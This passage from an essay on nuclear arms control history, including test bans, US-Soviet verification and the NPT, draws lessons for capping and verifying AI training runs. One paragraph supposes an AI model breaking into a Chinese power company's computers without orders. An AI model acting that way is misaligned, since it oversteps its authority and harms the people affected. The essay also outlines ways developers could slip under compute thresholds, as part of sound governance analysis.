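Random error added to the confusion, because if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will measure above the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, as did about the same number of American tests measured the same way. The Reagan administration nevertheless reported a "likely violation" in 1987. The next year, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the results confirmed the seismologists' corrections. Both countries finally ratified the treaty in 1990.

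### The ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits every nuclear explosion. The conference that negotiated it needed consensus and failed to reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and it still lacks ratification by nine: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted it down in 1999.

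The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), has certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. Some record seismic waves, some detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network can identify tests of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, and much smaller ones in some well-covered areas.

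The monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably under a kiloton. The sizes of the explosions were less certain. Seismologists at UC Santa Cruz (2019) estimated the last at about 250 kilotons, and AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* gives a range of 148 to 328. Proving that an explosion was nuclear requires radioactive evidence, which stations found after the 2006 and 2013 tests but not after the 2009 test. These tests were a fairly easy trial for the network, because North Korea announced them and wanted people to believe in them.

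A harder case arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China denies the charge. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. A Norwegian seismologist told NPR, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), that it could have been an explosion of tens of tons, or of up to a kiloton if set off in a cavity, but that it could also have been natural. The CTBTO found two tiny events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of recordings for faint signals resembling earlier ones and found 30 candidate events in the region, mostly at times of day that suggest mining.

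Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. President Trump had already said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that an American test would probably prompt other countries to test too, and recommends voluntary checks at the old test sites until the treaty takes effect.

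### Did the bans slow weapons development?

The 1963 test ban treaty did little to limit nuclear testing or weapons development. The United States had conducted about 300 tests by the end of 1962 and conducted some 730 more before it stopped in 1992. The Soviet total rose from about 220 to more than 700. Laboratories used underground tests to develop the small warheads for multiple-warhead missiles, which made a first strike more tempting.

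The 150-kiloton limit had little effect on the power of weapons, because designers could test a weapon at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. The American W88 warhead, which entered service around 1989, has a yield of roughly 475 kilotons. Better guidance also made large yields less important. Halving a missile's typical miss distance improves its chance of destroying a silo about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

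The end of testing in the 1990s has had more effect, though mostly on new kinds of weapon. Countries may still run computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. The National Research Council concluded that experienced countries can maintain and modify their weapons this way, but can be confident only in designs close to those they have tested. France, for instance, based a new warhead on a "robust" concept that it checked in its last test series. A test ban doesn't limit how many warheads a country can build, and the Pentagon estimates that China has grown its arsenal from about 200 warheads in 2019 to around 600.

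This arrangement favours countries with a long test record. The United States has data from more than a thousand tests and China from 45, so China would probably learn more from each new one. A newcomer has the least data to build on. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that inexperienced countries would learn little from tests small enough to hide, while experienced ones could hide more testing but needed it less. A ban can therefore be useful even if monitors miss the smallest explosions.

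### Limits on training runs

Like a test ban, a cap on AI training runs would restrict a technology at the stage where developers find out what it can do. A nuclear test yields only information, so a country that never tests can still build a bomb and hope that it works. A cap on training would be stricter in this respect, because the run produces the model itself and a developer who can't do the run doesn't have the model. It would also be harder to verify, because a training run doesn't send a shock wave through the Earth. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it takes records or inspections to learn what its chips have computed.

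Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties, not to cap training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach. The 2023 US executive order on AI also used a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

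*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning such a threshold into a limit, with a "pause button" for training runs above it. The paper favors compute over tests of dangerous abilities because regulators can measure compute before a model exists, and because tests may miss dangers nobody has thought of. These are good reasons to use compute as the trigger, but a fixed number would not stay meaningful for long.

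### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-modelling performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four. The four-year figure is below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and it predates AI systems that do much of the research themselves. A cap would slow this progress somewhat because, as Scher notes, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of some of the most important improvements appear only at scale.

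Distillation is a cheaper way under the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model, and greatly improved its reasoning. If the examples averaged 5,000 fragments of text, one pass through them took:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. Even including the smaller model's original training, the total was only about 3.5 × 10²⁴. In its guidance, the Commission tries to narrow this gap by counting the computation a developer uses to generate training data, but a regulator would have trouble counting answers taken secretly from a competitor's model.

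Developers can also spend more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or choose among many attempts. Epoch AI researchers suggested in 2023 that, on some tasks, using ten to a hundred times more computation per answer could make up for using about a tenth as much in training. This is too expensive for ordinary customers' questions, but it may be worth paying for on a few valuable problems, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or designing a better AI system. Those uses are among the ones that most worry regulators.

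A regulator can lower the threshold, and the Commission may do so without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests of models' abilities to decide when. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment proposed something similar for nuclear tests, starting with a 10-kiloton limit and reducing it as monitoring improved. But nuclear negotiators could wait until they were able to detect smaller explosions, whereas an AI threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, even if inspectors are no better at finding small training runs. Each reduction also brings more companies and universities under the rules.

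### How much doubt would governments accept?

Daley imagines an agreement less strict than a cap. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips the agreement covers, and failing to declare such a run would be illegal. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep building stronger models, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

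More detailed monitoring records make cheating harder, but they may also reveal how a rival trains its models. Concealing those details leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Daley also doubts that the country in the lead would accept any monitoring if it expected a temporary advantage to become permanent.

A nuclear test ban was judged adequate if its benefits outweighed the harm from undetected cheating. That standard was easier to meet because a weapons programme usually needs several tests. Suppose monitors have a 30% chance of catching each test. Over six independent tests, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. An AI developer might need only one illegal run, and the chance of catching it would still be 30%. If the run went undetected, the developer would have a finished model that it could copy,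 whereas a country that got away with one small nuclear test would have learned a little about a bomb.

Governments would therefore have reason to demand more certainty about training runs than they did about nuclear tests, but they would have weaker tools for getting it. They might accept more doubt if the agreement were meant only to give warning and they expected any lead to be short. Even then, inspections would have to be available as soon as the agreement took effect. The CTBT's inspections cannot begin until nine more states ratify the treaty, and six years after the tremor at Lop Nur, nobody has been able to inspect the site.

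## US–Soviet limits on arsenals and how they were checked

The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis gave their leaders a quicker way to exchange messages. From 1972 onward, the two countries also agreed to limits on how many weapons they could have, which test bans had not set.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's long message of 26 October 1962 took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Two days later he announced the settlement on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone many people picture, because written messages gave translators and leaders time to think.

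American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces nearby could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were flying there.

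Eight years later, in 1971, the two governments agreed on what they had to report. Each had to tell the other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each also had to announce tests of missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

### Counting launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each (later reduced to one site). The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had about 1,700 and the Soviet Union about 2,350.

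Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines. But they left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, just as the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. An American submarine with 16 launch tubes could attack 16 targets with the older Polaris missile and about 160 with its replacement, Poseidon, but it counted as 16 launchers either way. The Soviet Union soon followed, and both arsenals grew quickly under the freeze.

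SALT II, signed in June 1979, was meant to close this gap. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits on those carrying multiple warheads. Satellites could not show what was inside a missile's nose, so the negotiators relied on flight tests. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the US Senate never voted on the treaty, but both countries largely kept to it until 1986.

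### When the numbers fell

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. A ban is easier to check than a limit because under a ban even one missile is a violation.

START I, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear arsenals. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

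| Agreement | What it counted | Date of figures | US long-range warheads | Soviet or Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Missile launchers | 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| SALT II | Launchers and bombers | 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| START I | A set number of warheads for each type of missile or bomber | September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| START I | Same | December 2001 | 5,949 | 5,518 |
| New START | Warheads actually on missiles, plus one per bomber | February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
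| New START | Same | September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 |

Part of the fall between 2001 and 2011 comes from the change in counting rules. Under New START, a bomber also counts as one warhead, even if it can carry many.

The treaties account for only part of the cuts. The total American stockpile, including short-range and stored weapons, fell from 22,217 in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, and START I took effect only in December of that year. Many of the weapons cut were short-range ones that President George H. W. Bush withdrew in 1991 without a treaty or inspections, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts. Better relations made both the withdrawals and the treaties possible. However, START I let each country verify the other's long-range cuts, which mattered more once relations worsened.

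### From satellites to opened missiles

SALT I relied on "national technical means", the treaties' term for satellites, radars and other equipment that a country operates from outside the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide weapons from it. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

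The later treaties added several other checks:

- **Data exchange.** The two countries gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations. New START gave each missile and bomber its own identifying number, and the two sides updated the lists twice a year.
- **Notifications.** Between updates, each country reported changes, such as a missile moving to a repair plant. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices in New START's first twelve years, or about six a day.
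- **Portal monitoring.** Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked large vehicles leaving it. The factory still made a legal missile that resembled a banned one, so they used an X-ray machine to look inside the canisters. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.
- **On-site inspection.** Inspectors arrived at short notice to compare what they found with the lists.

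New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors named the base only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there. At the base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. Crews opened its nose and put covers over the warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object under a cover was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

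Checking so few missiles was enough to make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a country with 300 missiles secretly put one extra warhead on 60 of them. A randomly chosen missile would have a 20% chance of revealing this, so over ten inspections the chance of catching it would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The cheating side would have gained 60 warheads, about 4% of the limit. But none of these treaties limited warheads in storage or required inspectors to watch a warhead being dismantled.

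### New START's last years

The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits. The State Department later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but inspectors were no longer opening missiles to count the warheads inside.

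In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The two governments made no formal agreement to do so, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. The complaint was self-serving, but an inspector who confirms where the bombers are learns something an attacker would want to know.

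### The price of being inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that countries seldom agree to limit their weapons because verification can threaten their security. Two rivals that both arm spend a great deal and may end up no safer, so both should prefer a deal in which they arm less. Each needs to see enough of the other's forces to confirm compliance, but the same access may show where those forces are and how to destroy them. If detecting cheating requires more access than a country can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both governments sincerely want one.

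Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors had some basis, because some UN weapons inspectors worked with American intelligence and the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998.

Their theory also fits the timing of the US–Soviet agreements. By 1972 satellites were already photographing each side's silos, so checking a limit on silos exposed little new information. The treaties counted missile submarines without requiring either country to reveal their locations at sea, which protected each country's ability to retaliate. But the theory doesn't fully explain why the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in 1987. It did so largely because Gorbachev wanted better relations with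 the West, even though the secrets inspectors could see were no less sensitive than before.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They expect arms control to be hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and when it is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. AI has both properties. Inspectors of such a technology need more access to tell military from civilian uses, and that access exposes more secrets.

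### What could inspectors check in a data centre?

The United States and China could agree to test every new frontier model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips in declared data centres did the work their owners reported and that each model passed its tests. They would also have to look for undeclared work in those data centres and in hidden ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

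It proposes six layers of verification. Each could provide evidence by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A chip running a program its owner has not declared | Basic versions are common; versions that could resist a state need research |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Needs new equipment and ways to analyse the data |
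| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations or secret sites known to staff | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a data centre did | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, or plans to cheat | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |

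Inspectors could combine power meters with a method that repeats part of a training run. The developer keeps encrypted copies of the model from several points in the run. Inspectors choose a stretch between two copies and repeat it on a small group of chips that both countries trust. If the developer reported honestly, the repeated work should turn the earlier copy into the later one. The meters give a separate estimate of all the computing in the building, and the declared work has to add up to that estimate.

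Inspectors' estimates would have to be fairly exact. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the estimates were 5% out, the owner could hide a training run of more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the furthest from ready. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who uses which chips. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against people trying to disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own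 operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

### Baker's case for optimism

Before the six-layer proposal, its lead author, Mauricio Baker, compared the two technologies in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation would include secure ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and a partial inspection system, set up early, that governments could quickly extend after a crisis. The hotline is some evidence that governments can move fast at such times, since the superpowers agreed on it within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis.

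Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 18 experts. They add that determined cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers may also not be fully independent. If a government can keep the staff of a secret project loyal, whistleblower programmes and interviews would both fail, and spying would be harder.

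The objection about software is that inspectors may count the wrong thing. SALT I counted launchers while the number of warheads rose, and a treaty that counted computing operations could miss better algorithms or distillation. Baker and colleagues accept that proving a model used fewer than a set number of operations does not prove that it is safe. SALT II and START I improved on SALT I by changing what they counted, but this took years of negotiation, during which warheads did not become several times more powerful, as AI models might.

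Secrecy is harder to protect in a data centre than at a missile base. Inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide their design. To check whether a training run followed the rules, they may need to know what data it used and what the model can do, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Encryption and trusted chips might let a machine run the checks and reveal only the result, but the United States and China would both have to trust the machine. China would have reason to worry about hidden access in chips designed by American companies, and the United States would worry about anything China had installed. Baker and colleagues hope that jointly vetted devices outside the chips could avoid this problem, since inspectors could add some of them to existing hardware.

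The timetable may be the biggest difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. Frontier training compute has been doubling about every six months, and at that rate it would grow roughly 2,000-fold in five and a half years. The task would also get harder if more countries learned to make advanced chips during that time. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, which is more achievable than making chips that nobody can tamper with.

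Baker's conclusion seems reasonable for large data centres that a government has declared, if work on the equipment starts well before the agreement. It is less convincing for a strict cap in the next few years. An early agreement would have to rely on evidence governments can already get, such as the location and power supply of large data centres, and would barely cover the models inside them. SALT I had the same weakness, but it led to better treaties.

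### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

The United States says that it and China have agreed to keep humans involved in major military action, but the two countries have announced no limits on the AI systems either may build. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement confirmed the arrangement and that the two governments also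 agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a similar exchange, in which officials compare how they assess and reduce particular risks without negotiating limits. Such talks largely avoid the problem Coe and Vaynman describe because they need no inspectors, but they can't assure either government that the other is holding back.

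On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump said afterwards that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also spoke against strict regulation that day, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne.

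Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. As of mid-November, public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hotline had no list of reportable incidents in 1963 either, but the two leaders using it would recognise a nuclear emergency without one.

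An AI incident may be much less obvious. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's computers, China might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the developer would first have to notice what its model had done and tell the US government. China would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. It would have no easy way to check that the model had acted without orders, whereas in 1967 the Soviet Union could watch where Johnson's aircraft went.

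## Civilian technology in return for restraint: Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

US–Soviet arms control bound two countries that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Most other countries had none, and both superpowers wanted to keep it that way. Threats alone would not achieve this, so they also offered help with nuclear reactors, medicine and research to countries that promised not to build a bomb. However, this help could also be useful for building one.

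### Eisenhower's offer

In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), the agency would share it with other countries for peaceful uses such as farming. Eisenhower thought the contributions could start small, without the worldwide inspections that earlier negotiators had failed to agree on. Material in the agency's store would be unavailable for bombs, though the United States had by far the most to spare.

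The shared pool never amounted to much, because countries preferred to deal directly with suppliers. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow more nuclear exports, and by October 1956 the United States had negotiated agreements with 39 countries. It sold or gave away research reactors, fuel and heavy water, and it trained foreign scientists. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, the United States and other countries published much once-secret research, including methods for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and Iran all received American research reactors. The first exported fuel contained at most 20% uranium-235, but later shipments reached about 90%, which is weapon-grade. The United States has spent decades trying to get that fuel back.

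In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, pointed out to Dulles, the US secretary of state, that power reactors would also make material for bombs. Dulles reportedly had to ask his advisers whether this was true.

### A reactor for India

In 1955 Canada offered India a 40-megawatt research reactor as part of an aid programme. The United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for it the next year, and the reactor, known as CIRUS, started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, so India could make the fuel itself. Such a reactor produces about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it generates for a day. If CIRUS ran at full power two-thirds of the time, its yearly output would be:

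40 × 365 × 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 8,800 grams

India's first nuclear device used about six kilograms of plutonium. The CIRUS reactor often ran poorly early on, but it had many years to produce that much.

India had promised Canada to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the American heavy-water contract contained a similar promise. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. In 1964 India opened a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. The United States warned India in 1970 that it would consider it a breach to use plutonium made with American heavy water in any nuclear explosion, whatever India called the explosion. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning in 1971, but India did not accept his reading of the agreement.

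On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim was less absurd than it sounds now, because both superpowers had programmes to dig canals or release natural gas with nuclear explosives. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the argument was about two contracts, one with Canada for the reactor that made the plutonium and one with the United States for the reactor's heavy water. Neither contract defined "peaceful". American officials at first suggested that the American heavy water had leaked away and that India had replaced it. In 1976 the State Department conceded that some of it had probably still been in the reactor when it made the plutonium.

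Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and supplier countries began to coordinate their exports. India continued without their help and later built a larger reactor itself. It would probably have got a bomb without CIRUS, since it had good scientists and a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour in China, but it would have taken longer.

### Does civilian help spread weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed. The link was strongest for countries that also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that trained staff and equipment make a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, and that leaders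 are tempted to start one when a crisis comes.

Nicholas Miller, by contrast, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons between 1954 and 2000 than countries without them. Miller accepts that power programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and make the country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it comes to rely on imported fuel and parts. A count of the countries that have built nuclear weapons supports his finding. Of the ten (today's nine and South Africa, which gave its weapons up), only India and Pakistan had a commercial nuclear power station running before they had a bomb.

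The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds and Miller counted power programmes. A research reactor and a few hundred trained scientists can get a weapons programme started, but a government with many power stations has more to lose by seeking weapons. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig objected that only a narrower kind of help is dangerous. In Kroenig's study, countries that received "sensitive" assistance, such as a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, were more likely to get the bomb. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) similarly found that IAEA technical aid for producing and processing nuclear fuel was associated with weapons programmes.

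All these studies rest on very few cases. Perhaps 15 to 20 countries, depending on who is counting, have ever seriously pursued the bomb, in roughly 6,500 country-years up to 2000. The average chance of a country starting in a given year was therefore about 0.2% to 0.3%. Even if civilian help multiplied that chance by five, it would be no more than about 1.5% a year. Reclassifying two or three doubtful countries could change the result a good deal. Counting agreements is also a crude measure of help, since some led to a reactor and others to almost nothing. And a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to sign more agreements, so wanting a bomb may lead a country to seek civilian help. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but no dataset records what leaders privately intended.

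### The treaty, article by article

Serious negotiations on a nonproliferation treaty began in Geneva in 1965, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the United States and the Soviet Union as tacit partners in the talks. The two superpowers wrote the core prohibitions, and countries without the bomb pressed for firmer promises on civilian technology and disarmament in return.

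| Article | What it provides | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states give the weapons to nobody and help no other country to make them | Nobody named |
| II | All other members neither make nor accept nuclear weapons | Nobody named; in practice the IAEA and the UN Security Council |
| III | Non-nuclear members accept IAEA safeguards, and no member exports nuclear material to them without safeguards | The IAEA's board, which can report a country to the Security Council |
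| IV | Members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and promise to share it as fully as possible | Nobody named |
| V | Non-nuclear members share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Never put into practice |
| VI | All members negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming | Nobody named |
| VII | Groups of countries may ban nuclear weapons from their regions | The countries concerned |
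| VIII | Members may meet every five years to review the treaty; amendments need the consent of all the nuclear-weapon states | The members |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a device before 1967 | Fixed by the date |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests | The member that is leaving |

The cut-off date in Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits nuclear-weapon status to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The exchange is uneven, because non-nuclear members make a definite promise that inspectors can check, while these five promise to negotiate on disarmament and have no deadline. The International Court of Justice said in a non-binding 1996 opinion that this promise includes a duty to bring the talks to a conclusion. Members also disagree about whether Article IV gives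 them a right to enrichment or reprocessing, since it mentions neither.

### More than half a century of the treaty

The treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. About 190 countries belong. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, five are the treaty's recognised nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea is the only country that has joined, left and tested a bomb.

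North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors. In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, it announced that it would leave, but it suspended the decision one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other members have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no penalty for it, though it imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, but North Korea had produced plutonium in its own reactor while it was still a member. The treaty does not require a country that leaves to give up what it received or made.

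Disarmament has been slower than non-nuclear countries hoped. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has given up its weapons. China is adding to its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own (Perry World House, 2026).

This resentment has damaged the treaty's review conferences, the last three of which ended without agreement. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed ban on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia blocked the final document over its wording on a Ukrainian power station that Russian troops had occupied. In May 2026 the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, and the members still could not agree on it, according to Perry World House. The treaty has survived because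 these failures left every member's obligations in force, but three in a row make it harder to ask non-nuclear members for anything new, such as stricter inspections.

### Would the members have abstained anyway?

Since countries choose whether to join the treaty, a lower rate of bomb-seeking among members is weak evidence that it works. Suppose ten out of 100 countries want a bomb, and the treaty changes none of their decisions. Two of those ten join, along with 88 of the other 90. Two of the 90 members then pursue a bomb, or about 2%, compared with eight of the ten outsiders, or 80%, which makes the treaty look extremely successful.

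In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from this kind of selection. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments in general, then compared similarly willing countries that had and had not joined the NPT. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

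This is better evidence than the raw count, though a general willingness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to whether a country wants a bomb. Iraq and Libya both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued a bomb anyway. The method may also miss part of the treaty's benefit, because the treaty could lead even non-members to forgo nuclear weapons by making them more confident that their neighbours will. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say by how much.

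### Chips in return for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) applies the same kind of exchange to AI. The United States and its allies would lead a group whose members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from outsiders. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, or cash. An international body would set the standards and check on members, and each member would enforce the standards through its own laws. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and models. This is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the leading countries would have to hold their own developers to the same standards as other members.

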